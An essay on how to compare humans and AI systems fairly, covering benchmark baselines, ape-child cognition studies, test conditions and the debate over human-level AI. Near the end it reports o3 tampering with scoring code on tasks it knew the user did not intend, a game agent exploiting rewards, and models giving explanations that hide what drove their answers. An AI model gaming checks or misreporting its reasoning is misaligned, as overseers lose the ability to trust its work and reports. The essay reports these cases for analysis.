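Some researchers openly let the people in their baseline use AI. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts or answers customers' questions about flights. The builder has to interview a simulated business user, who reveals the details only when asked. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running Opus 4.8. The paper compares their results with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone.

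Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored about 58% and the model about 54%. But with only two people per task, the comparison depends heavily on which human score is the baseline. The better person on each task averaged 66%, well above the model, and the worse one averaged 49%, below it.

These scores compare people using Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.8 alone, so the difference is roughly what a person adds to that model. They don't measure how well people build agents unaided. People seem to help partly by asking better questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements from the simulated user, compared with 59% for the model alone. A person could also lower the score. On slide presentations, the model alone scored 70%, and the two people who could use it scored 43% and 64%.

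The comparison doesn't cleanly measure even that contribution, because Opus 4.8 ran alone in a harness that Srivastava and colleagues had built, while the people used it through Claude Code. A newer model, Opus 5, scored 45% overall in the harness and 59% in Claude Code with a similar setting. On the invoice task, where people had their largest lead over Opus 4.8, switching to Claude Code raised Opus 5's score from 26% to 82%. Some of the apparent human contribution may therefore come from better software. Testing Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code would help separate the two. Opus 4.8's average also leaves out failed attempts, which favours the model.

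In their benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn instead gave the human experts and the models under test the same AI programmer, also Opus 4.8, to write their code. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Since both sides had the same programming help, the scores mainly reflect differences in research judgement.

The Prolific workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* could use AI tools to look things up but were told not to rely on them exclusively. Their average score therefore mixes human ability with an unknown amount of AI help. It may reflect how such people work now, but we can't use it to compare people with AI.

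### Choosing people to fit the purpose

The right group depends on the comparison. A hospital deciding whether a program should read X-rays needs scores from the doctors who read them now, with their usual time and equipment. A government that wants to know whether a model gives amateurs the skills of specialists needs scores from both groups, which GPQA provides. A claim about people in general needs a broad sample. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least upper secondary education, while Romero and colleagues try to estimate scores for the whole world population. Researchers would need well-paid experts and teams with plenty of time to say that a machine surpasses anything people can do. An employer whose staff already use AI assistants should let participants use them too, but a psychologist studying human reasoning should not.

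Letting researchers choose participants to fit a purpose also lets them choose whichever purpose gives the result they want. If a model scores 54% on AppSci-Bench, its developer could call it better than a human applied scientist by citing the weaker participants, and a rival could call it worse by citing the stronger ones. Good faith doesn't remove the problem. Epoch AI offered human baselines from 19% to 52%, and worked out several of them after seeing the results. It explained each baseline and published the contest results, so readers can judge its choices.

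Researchers can prevent much of this by naming the population, the statistic and the conditions before they test the model, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. They then can't switch groups later, but they can still pick an easy group at the start. For example, a company could commit in advance to beating the average crowd worker on a legal test, and then announce that its model is "human-level" at law when it succeeds. Readers still have to check whether the people who took the test are the people the claim is about. If the researchers publish every participant's answers, others can recalculate the baseline with a different statistic, but they would have to recruit lawyers to compare the model with lawyers.

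## Giving humans and machines comparable tests

A test can give a misleading result if the people and the machine take it under different conditions, even when researchers have chosen the right people and announced their statistic in advance. One side may have more time, a clearer explanation or a way of answering that suits it better. Psychologists who compare apes with children have argued about such differences for decades, and much of what they learned applies to tests of AI.

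### Sixteen tasks for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The other six were about the social world, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze.

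The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should do better on both kinds of task. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should be ahead only on the social tasks.

| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
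| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the second explanation. But the tie on the physical tasks depends on which tasks the battery included. Chimpanzees did much better than children at using a stick (74% against 23%), which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children would average about 73% and the chimpanzees about 68%. Much of the social gap also comes from one task, copying a demonstrated solution, which children did 86% of the time and chimpanzees 10%. Without it, the gap shrinks from 38 points to about 20, which is still large.

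Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, later gave the battery to 18 macaques and baboons. To the researchers' surprise, the monkeys scored largely like the apes. Either monkeys and apes differ less than most researchers assumed, or the tasks are too coarse to show the difference.

Every species was given the same tasks, but under different circumstances. A human tested all the participants, so only the children dealt with a member of their own species. Each child also had a parent in the room, whom the researchers had told not to help. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged the issue of humans designing and running the battery. They replied that the children were shyer than the apes in a separate test of temperament, and that boldness was unrelated to anyone's social scores. This is good evidence that nervousness did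 not hold the apes back, but it doesn't address differences in experience. The children had spent their whole lives in families where people point at things and show each other how to do tasks. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but that may not be equivalent.

### Nine studies and a six-metre walk

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, examined nine studies that reported a human advantage in social understanding, including the one by Herrmann and colleagues. In all nine, the apes and humans differed in test setting, relevant experience, recruitment and test procedure. In eight, they also differed in age. One study compared one-year-old infants with apes that were 19 years old on average. Any of these differences could have produced a gap that the researchers attributed to evolution.

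Experience seems to matter a good deal. In one of the nine studies, eight apes did worse than young children at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. Two of the eight, an orangutan named Chantek and a chimpanzee named Erika, had grown up in human surroundings. When Leavens compared only those two with the children, the apes did about as well. Two animals are too few to show how most apes would do after such an upbringing, but the original average combined apes with very different preparation.

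Another study, *Differences in the Nonverbal Requests of Great Apes and Human Infants* (van der Goot, Tomasello and Liszkowski, 2014), compared how infants and apes ask for things. Twenty 12-month-olds played a game until they ran out of toys. More toys were visible in a mesh box, 0.95 metres away in some trials and 1.8 metres away in others. Nine infants asked by pointing from where they sat, seven crawled to the box, one did both and three did neither. The apes' reward was banana, and the extra pieces were 6 metres away. Ten of the twelve apes asked for them, all after walking over to the food. The researchers concluded that infants can direct someone's attention to an object from afar because they rely on a shared understanding of the situation, and that apes don't communicate in this way.

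Van der Goot and colleagues chose 6 metres because it was the longest distance the enclosure allowed, and they expected a long walk to give the apes more reason to stay put and point. The infants had pointed more often when the toys were farther away. But an ape may have had another reason to move, because a person 6 metres away might not notice a gesture.

In *Apes Point from a Distance*, Leavens (2015) describes a follow-up in which he and his colleagues showed food to 166 chimpanzees at distances similar to those in the infant experiment. About half the chimpanzees signalled from a distance and half moved closer first, much as the infants had.

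This result refutes the claim that apes never ask from a distance. It doesn't prove that distance explains the earlier result, because the two ape studies differed in other ways too. In the first, for example, the apes received food only at the place they had to leave. Van der Goot and colleagues had also invited only infants whose parents said they could already point, which excluded the infants most likely to behave like the apes.

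### What control conditions can rule out

The primatologist Christophe Boesch had made a similar complaint ten years earlier in *What Makes Us Human (Homo sapiens)?* (2007), which reviewed 23 studies that directly compared humans with apes on cognitive tasks. When a physical barrier separated the apes but not the humans from the experimenter, 13 of 16 studies found humans superior. Only one of the seven studies without that difference did. Humans were also found superior in 11 of the 12 studies in which the children had a parent with them, but in only three of the other 11. All ten studies with both the barrier difference and a parent present favoured humans, and none of the five with neither did.

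These figures are striking, but nobody assigned barriers and parents to studies at random, and the studies tested different abilities. If researchers mostly used barriers and parents when they tested social skills, and children are better at those skills, the same pattern would appear even if barriers and parents had no effect. Boesch pointed out that researchers could measure the effect of each difference by adding control trials, but as far as he knew nobody had done so.

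He also argued that some experiments measured something different from what the researchers intended. When a chimpanzee has to work out what a human knows, the experiment tests how well chimpanzees understand humans, whereas children in the equivalent experiment have to understand a member of their own species.

Tomasello and Call (2008), in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, replied that experimenters had already controlled for most of these problems. Tomasello (2018), in *Great Apes and Human Development*, accepts that the conditions for apes and children are not identical, and gives an example of how controls deal with this. Some apes failed a test of whether they understood that a person had a false belief, but did well with the same experimenter and set-up when they only had to distinguish a person who knew something from one who didn't. So the experimenter's species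 can't by itself explain their failure.

The argument is that a handicap affecting two tests equally can't explain why someone passes one and fails the other. It fails if the handicap matters more on the harder test. A noisy room may stop a student from doing long division in her head even if she can still add two numbers there.

Control conditions can rule out particular explanations of a failure, but they can't show that the subject would fail every other test. Tomasello's account of his own research gives two examples. In his group's early experiments, apes had to cooperate with a human, and they mostly failed. Then Brian Hare suggested making chimpanzees compete with each other for food, and the lower-ranking animals turned out to know whether a dominant rival could see the food. Later, researchers tracked where apes looked and found that they anticipated where a person with a false belief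 would go, although in many studies apes still did not act on such beliefs. In both cases, a new kind of test led the researchers to credit apes with more ability than before.

Tomasello and Call also defended the use of captive apes. They argued that no evidence showed captive apes have fewer skills than wild ones, and that some evidence showed apes raised by humans have more. The second point also supports their critics' argument, because if upbringing can improve an ape's skills, a difference in upbringing can produce a gap between apes and children.

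### Three ways to make a comparison fair

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applies these lessons to machines. He begins with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. In experiments, though, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, so their clumsy hands hide what they know. Firestone argues that strange mistakes by machines may also come from superficial limits, and describes three ways to find out, each with an experiment on image-recognition programs.

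One way to make tests comparable is to give machines human limits. A program reads the exact values in an image file, while a person sees the picture on a screen, through eyes that lose fine detail. A change to a photograph that is too small for people to see can make a program name the wrong object, and some researchers took this as evidence that programs and people process images in very different ways. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several programs and looked for changes that still fooled them. To make the programs call a cat a dog, the researchers now had to add features that looked doglike to people as well. People who saw the altered picture briefly also tended to call it a dog. At least some of the original difference between programs and people therefore came from the eye, not from later processing.

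The opposite approach gives people a machine's limits. Some programs confidently label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe the same picture as grey bars on a swirling background, but the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from such labels too, the participants picked the program's answer more often than chance would predict. Researchers dispute how far this explains the programs' odd answers. Marin Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments for *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that agreement between people and programs was much weaker and more variable than earlier work had suggested, and that it depended on which images the researchers chose.

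Researchers can also adapt the task separately to humans and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch shrinks slightly. When Shimon Ullman and colleagues gave programs the same patches, the programs' accuracy declined gradually. They concluded that human vision depends on small, indivisible features and machine vision doesn't. However, they had found the patches by testing people. Christina Funke and colleagues let a program determine its own patches, and its accuracy then fell just as sharply. People and the program still needed different patches, but Firestone considers this difference less important than the one Ullman and colleagues had proposed.

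The third approach gives humans and machines different materials. Firestone defends this, though it can look like cheating, by pointing out that psychologists do it all the time. They reward rats with water, children with stickers and adults with money, because giving a rat money would reveal nothing about how rats learn from rewards.

Some differences between people and machines remain after these adjustments. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. For one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone argues that none of his three adjustments could explain this result, because people and networks chose between the same two labels, the images were simple, and adding human limits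 to the networks would hardly help them. He accepts that some other test might still reveal the ability in these networks. His conclusion covers only networks of that type, and he mentions that Funke and colleagues had already found a less efficient way for a network to solve such problems.

### The same question in a different form

For language models, the counterpart of the retina is the tokeniser, which divides text into chunks called tokens before the model processes it. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that models can seem bad at arithmetic with large numbers because of how the tokeniser groups the digits. A tokeniser that forms groups of three from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. To add 891, the model needs the last three digits, 567, but no single token contains them. Writing the number as 1,234,567 keeps those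 digits together. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that commas greatly improved the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Commas also help people read long numbers, so testers can use them for both humans and models without putting either at a disadvantage.

Layout can have an even larger effect. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing details such as spacing and punctuation shifted the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. A person would barely notice most of these changes, so giving people and models the same wording doesn't guarantee that the question is equally clear to both. Testers can try several layouts and report the range of scores. If the human average lies inside that range, whether the model scores above or below it depends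 on the layout.

Instructions matter too, especially if they affect whether the model writes out its working. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". Writing out the steps helps a language model much as scrap paper helps a person, so comparing a model that must answer at once with people who have paper underrates the model. Today's leading models usually work through a problem before they answer, so the comparison is now often unfair to people who have to do everything in their heads.

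Memory aids can still affect how well the newest systems score. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves than with the standard software. Human players remember their earlier thoughts without an adapter, so there is a good case for letting the model keep its reasoning when comparing how well humans and machines work out an unfamiliar game. The standard software is better for comparing different models under one fixed procedure.

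Giving humans and models the same tools may not help them equally. A search engine helps someone who knows what to look for, and the ability to run programs helps a model far more than it helps a historian who can't code. Testers also have to exclude any tool that does what they want to measure, so they can reasonably allow a calculator in a test of financial planning but not in a test of multiplication.

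Repeated attempts can raise a score without any improvement in ability. If a machine has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A machine with an independent 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the attempts tend to fail on the same problems. A machine that always solves the same fifth of the problems, and never the rest, still scores 20% after ten attempts. Someone also has to pick out the correct answer. Software tests can do that for a computer program, but a client who receives ten different pieces of legal advice may have no way to tell which is right. Firestone mentions a related advantage in image recognition, where benchmarks often count a program as correct if the right label is among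 its top few guesses. People could give several guesses too, but researchers usually ask them for one.

### Auxiliary task demands

Psychologists use the term "auxiliary task demands" for whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand a story but not the question about it. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied the same problem in language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They tested reasoning by analogy, resisting a tempting wrong answer, predicting a missing word and judging grammar. The models ranged from about one billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

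Hu and Frank tested each of four abilities with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. In the reasoning tasks, the model had to write the answer under the more demanding method, but only had to favour the right answer over wrong ones under the other. In the language tasks, they asked the model a question about the text for the more demanding method, and measured the probabilities it gave to words and sentences for the other. For example, a model may give "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here" and still answer wrongly when asked which sentence is grammatical. Models scored lower under the more demanding methods for all four abilities, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training.

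Guessing may explain part of the gap in the reasoning tasks, because a model that chooses between given answers is sometimes right by luck. It explains little of the gap in the grammar task, where both methods had two possible answers.

Task demands can distort a comparison between models and people. Suppose a small model could answer 60% of a test's questions if the format caused no errors, but it handles the format only half the time. If format errors are independent of which questions it could answer, it scores 30%. A large model could answer 80% and handles the format 95% of the time, so under the same assumption it scores 76%. People could answer 70% and always handle the format, so they score 70%. People therefore score 40 points higher than the small model, although the gap would be only 10 points without format errors. The large model's lead over people shrinks from 10 points to 6.

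Reading a model's probabilities removes most of the demands of the task but creates a new mismatch, because nobody can read the equivalent numbers from a person's brain. People have to answer the question, and their attention can slip when they do. A tester should use the probabilities to find out whether a small model has learned English grammar, but should make the model answer, as a proofreader would, to find out whether it can replace one.

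### Identical treatment or the best conditions for each

Many of these disputes arise because people use "fair" in two senses. A fair test can mean one that treats humans and machines identically, or one that gives each the conditions in which it does best. The two standards can produce opposite rankings, as in this invented test of 100 tax questions.

| Conditions | Accountants | Machine | Result |
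|---|---|---|---|
| Both: two minutes per question, no aids, one attempt | 50 | 70 | Machine ahead by 20 |
| Accountants: two hours per question, tax manuals and a spreadsheet. Machine: its best prompt, a search tool and a calculator | 92 | 85 | Accountants ahead by 7 |

The accountants gain 42 points from better conditions and the machine gains 15. The results from both conditions are valid. The test with a two-minute limit and no help shows who is better at answering tax questions that way, which matters to a company that runs a telephone advice line on those terms. The test with suitable support shows how well each can do the work. It comes closer to measuring competence and is more useful to a firm that will equip whichever it chooses.

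Testing humans and machines under identical conditions still requires someone to decide which conditions to make identical, and at what level. A time limit that is ample for a machine may be too short for a person, so the choice of limit can determine which scores higher. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues compared human experts with the AI agents of the time on seven machine-learning research problems. Both sides had equal time in each comparison, but the result depended on how much time they had. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, divided over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

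A different weakness of the best-conditions standard is that nobody knows when conditions are best. A tester can try a thousand prompts on a machine in a day but can't try a thousand teaching methods on the same accountant, so the machine's score is likely to be closer to its true best. Comparative psychologists have the same difficulty with apes. Leavens and colleagues argue that researchers may seriously consider that a species lacks an ability only after very extensive training has failed to produce it. By that rule, an afternoon's failure shows little, but the rule doesn't specify how many years of training would be enough. Testers can decide when to stop by setting a spending limit. For example, they could allow each side $200 per question, including wages, computing and preparation, and look for the best result each can achieve within that budget.

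When the two standards disagree, testers can find out why by changing one condition at a time, as Boesch recommended for apes. Suppose the accountants score 56 with two hours but no manuals or spreadsheet, and 87 with both aids but only ten minutes. Most of their improvement would then come from the aids rather than the extra time. If the advice line gave its accountants manuals, a spreadsheet and eight more minutes per call, they could beat the machine's best score of 85.

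## Scoring machines against an idealised human

Even when the conditions are fair, testers have to decide what a wrong answer shows. If a program mislabels a photograph or gives a false reason for a decision, they tend to ask whether a competent person would have done the same. Often nobody has tested people on this, so the testers rely on a flattering view of human ability.

### Three ways to misjudge a non-human

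The philosopher Cameron Buckner distinguishes three easily confused errors in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. One is anthropomorphism, which means crediting a non-human with human psychological traits on too little evidence. A woman who says her dog chewed the sofa out of spite makes this error if boredom would explain the damage just as well. Psychologists have long guarded against it with Morgan's Canon, the rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one, such as simple association, accounts for it.

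Anthropocentrism ties an ability to the way humans show it, without a good theoretical reason. For example, someone who assumes that only animals navigating by sight can have mental maps overlooks bats and dolphins, which might build maps from echoes. Buckner accepts that some human-centred definitions are harmless, because a few traits may be unique to humans, probably including grammar that nests clauses inside clauses.

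Buckner coined the term "anthropofabulation" in 2013 for defining an ability by reference to humans while holding a false belief about them. For example, a critic might say a machine can't be rational because it has no direct access to the causes of its own decisions. If people have no such access either, the critic is holding the machine to a standard that people don't meet. Correcting this mistake takes evidence about people, whereas better evidence about the animal or machine can correct anthropomorphism.

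### How a shared failing counts against one side

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner applies this idea to deep neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple connected units. He says critics judge these networks against a common-sense picture of people, who are supposed to reason dispassionately, know their own motives and be little influenced by their surroundings. Much psychological research contradicts this picture. When a network shows a weakness, critics therefore record it as a difference from people, who may have the same weakness.

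The idealised picture of humans also makes it easy to overlook the help that people receive. Researchers who assume that human success owes nothing to the surroundings may see no harm in testing a child on a parent's lap and a chimpanzee behind a screen. Buckner thinks this helps explain why researchers overlooked the mismatches in testing conditions that Boesch listed.

He argues that four popular criticisms don't show that networks and brains are fundamentally different, but he doesn't claim that networks are intelligent. He leaves aside language, causal reasoning and the transfer of skills to very different tasks, so a critic could accept his argument and still think networks fall short in any of these areas.

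Buckner is also wary of demands for "real" or "genuine" learning. He cites Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who count something as real learning only if the learner can justify it from formal definitions, as a mathematics student can. By that standard, learning to walk or talk would not count as real learning for children.

### Four charges against neural networks

Critics say networks need far more data than people. AlphaGo, for example, learned from over 160,000 recorded games of Go and more than 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human examples. Human vision takes in ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy, which may look like one example, provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays and recombines experiences during sleep, so he concludes that an infant may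 get tens of thousands of examples from those ten minutes.

That figure is generous, because a child learns less from thousands of nearly identical views of one toy than from views of thousands of toys. The reply is weaker still for language, which Buckner left out. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Even if a child's brain replayed every word a thousand times, the model would have had about 150 times as much material.

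Another part of his reply has become stronger. People can learn to draw an unfamiliar written character from a single example, but only after years of reading and writing. Language models can now learn some new tasks quickly after long training, as GPT-6 Astra did with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The clearest remaining difference is how much experience each needs before it can learn quickly.

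Critics call neural networks brittle because altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice can still fool a network. In a well-known case, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Buckner's best evidence in reply is a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who trained networks entirely on altered images with labels that looked wrong to people. These networks still classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers instead removed the features that made networks easy to fool, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

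So the networks had learned real regularities that people can't see, which is evidence against the charge that their success is a sham. But Buckner goes too far in suggesting that a network's answer to an altered image may be correct. The altered photograph still shows a panda, and a feature that usually indicates a gibbon can mislead, especially when someone has added it for that purpose. Buckner also relies on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess the networks' strange labels, but the reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues makes that finding less convincing.

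Buckner is more convincing when he answers the charge that networks are opaque. He argues that people are much better at justifying their decisions than at identifying what caused them. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of several options, and the experimenter secretly hands them a different one. Most then readily explain why they chose the option they had rejected.

Language models do something similar. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Anyone who counts this against models should also count choice blindness against people. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can alter any part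 of a network and observe the effect, which they can't do with a living person's brain.

The remaining criticism is that networks exploit rewards instead of solving problems. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly collecting bonus points instead of finishing the race. Buckner compares it with players of Fallout 4 who built and dismantled statues for twelve hours because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, because we blame its designers for the behaviour.

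But the players could presumably have gone back to the story if someone had asked them to, whereas nothing in the boat program's behaviour suggests that it could have finished the race. The comparison works better for recent language models, because testers can ask them about the goal. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated on some programming tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that scored its work. When METR asked o3 whether this was what the user intended, it answered no all ten times. The cheating therefore doesn't show that o3 failed to understand the task, although users still have just as much reason to worry about it.

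### Failures with other causes, successes by other means

Someone with an accurate view of people can still judge machines unfairly. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two ways this happens.

One, which they call "auxiliary oversight", is assuming that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. Hu and Frank showed that demanding test formats can cause such failures, but a model may also fail because it had too little computation. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. One question described someone who needed larger jars to hold glow sticks, and the model had to say what was too big. After a few rounds it favoured "jars", but with more rounds it switched to "glow sticks".

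One process inside a model can also interfere with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network as it learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method but still got new sums wrong because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its accuracy on new sums rose once those memorised answers faded.

Researchers still disagree about what letter puzzles show about language models' ability to reason by analogy. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on a range of analogy problems, including puzzles like this. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general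 ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. People must also track positions, but they can look back at the alphabet in front of them.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest a test for such excuses. A demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. Applying this test usually means examining the model's internal workings, but it can also help to give the model each letter's position and see whether the errors disappear. If they don't, counting wasn't the main problem. Without such a check, a model's defenders could excuse any failure.

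The other bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", means dismissing a success because the machine reached it by a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no school would teach that method. A network that only looks up memorised sums can't add, because it fails on new ones. Competence depends on how widely the method works. An unfamiliar method may fail in unfamiliar places, which is a reason to test it on more kinds of problem before deciding. Psychologists who want a model of human thought are right to reject a method people don't use, since they are asking how people do the task rather than whether the machine can do it.

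### The claim that AI has already reached human level

In February 2026, Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" current language models have general intelligence, and argue that much of the resistance to this conclusion comes from anthropocentric bias.

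*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the informal definition Chen and colleagues start from, which is that general intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that people have it. Since no person is infallible or good at everything, general intelligence can't require either. They argue that it doesn't require a body or independent goals either, citing Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. The remaining requirements are breadth across many subjects and depth within them. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should treat machines the same way.

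Chen and colleagues then describe three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson summarises for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as a person. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They say that leading models have reached the lower two levels, and that this is more than we ask of any individual person.

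| Premise | What it concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people have general intelligence | People | Tests showing that human ability is narrow |
| General intelligence needs breadth and depth, but not perfection, a body or independent goals | The human standard | A good reason why one of the excluded features is essential |
| Behaviour that is good evidence of intelligence in people is equally good evidence in machines | People and machines | Proof that the same behaviour predicts less about machines |
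| Leading language models behave in this way | Machines | Failures at tasks that ordinary people manage |

Only the last premise is about machines alone. Better models make it easier to defend but do little to support the others, so the dispute can continue however well the models perform. Goldfeder and colleagues would reject the first premise, because they consider human intelligence specialised. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in humans, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

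Several replies concern the premise that the same behaviour is equally good evidence in people and machines. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a big enough table of stored answers could handle any typed conversation without being intelligent. So how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and considering it isn't bias. Similarly, a shopper who can recognise fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that somebody has been making convincing imitations. Maudlin's example shows that behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models work like the table, which he accepts might have to be larger than the visible universe.

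Alfredo Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that statistical token prediction is a sufficient explanation of what language models do, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them. We have no such explanation for people. But we can know what engineers trained a model to do without knowing what methods it developed, and Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged. Vannacci's rule also has the odd consequence that if neuroscientists fully explained human behaviour, we would no longer have grounds to call people intelligent.

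A better reason for doubt comes from research on human intelligence, which the AGI debate has largely ignored, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a few good results tell us a lot about a person. We can't assume the same pattern holds in machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes this point about IQ tests, which at best reflect wider abilities only in humans. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly count the chairs in a room, but a machine with the same medal may not be able to, so it is reasonable to test the machine separately even if we would never test the student.

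In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus on the evidence about machines. They argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a system copes with new and uncertain situations, partly because developers train models on similar questions. They also play down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. That part of their reply is now out of date, because in May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's famous 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

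A useful comparison comes from a study that asked people and models to judge how reliable news sources were. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models often answered confidently. Marking the models down merely for using different criteria from people would be mechanistic chauvinism. But unjustified confidence is a fault in anyone, and the study looked for it in both groups.

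### A standard set too low

Other critics complain instead that Chen and colleagues ask too little of machines. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings, and that newer definitions are weaker. The philosopher Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve a body. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues excuse models from matching specialists in every field because no person can, even though models have far more data and memory than any person.

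Chen and colleagues are right that one person's limits show what general intelligence can't require. But the excuse that people fail too is easy to overuse. Chen and colleagues respond to the criticism that language models state falsehoods confidently by pointing out that people have false memories and biases. That answers the claim that a single false statement rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show that models are as reliable as people. If a lawyer cites a non-existent case once in 1,000 citations and a model does so once in 50, the model makes the error twenty times as often.

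Excusing each of a machine's failures because some person fails in the same way can also produce a standard below any real person, just as combining different people's strengths can produce one above everybody. In this invented example, three people and a machine take tests in three subjects.

| | Algebra | Contract law | Map-reading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 40 | 70 | 67 |
| Ben | 50 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
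| Cara | 60 | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Best human score in each subject | 90 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| Worst human score in each subject | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 62 | 74 |

A critic who compares the machine with the best person in each subject finds it inferior in all three, while a supporter who excuses any weakness that some person shares finds it acceptable in all of them. Neither compares it with any one person across the three subjects. On average, it does better than Ann and Ben and slightly worse than Cara.

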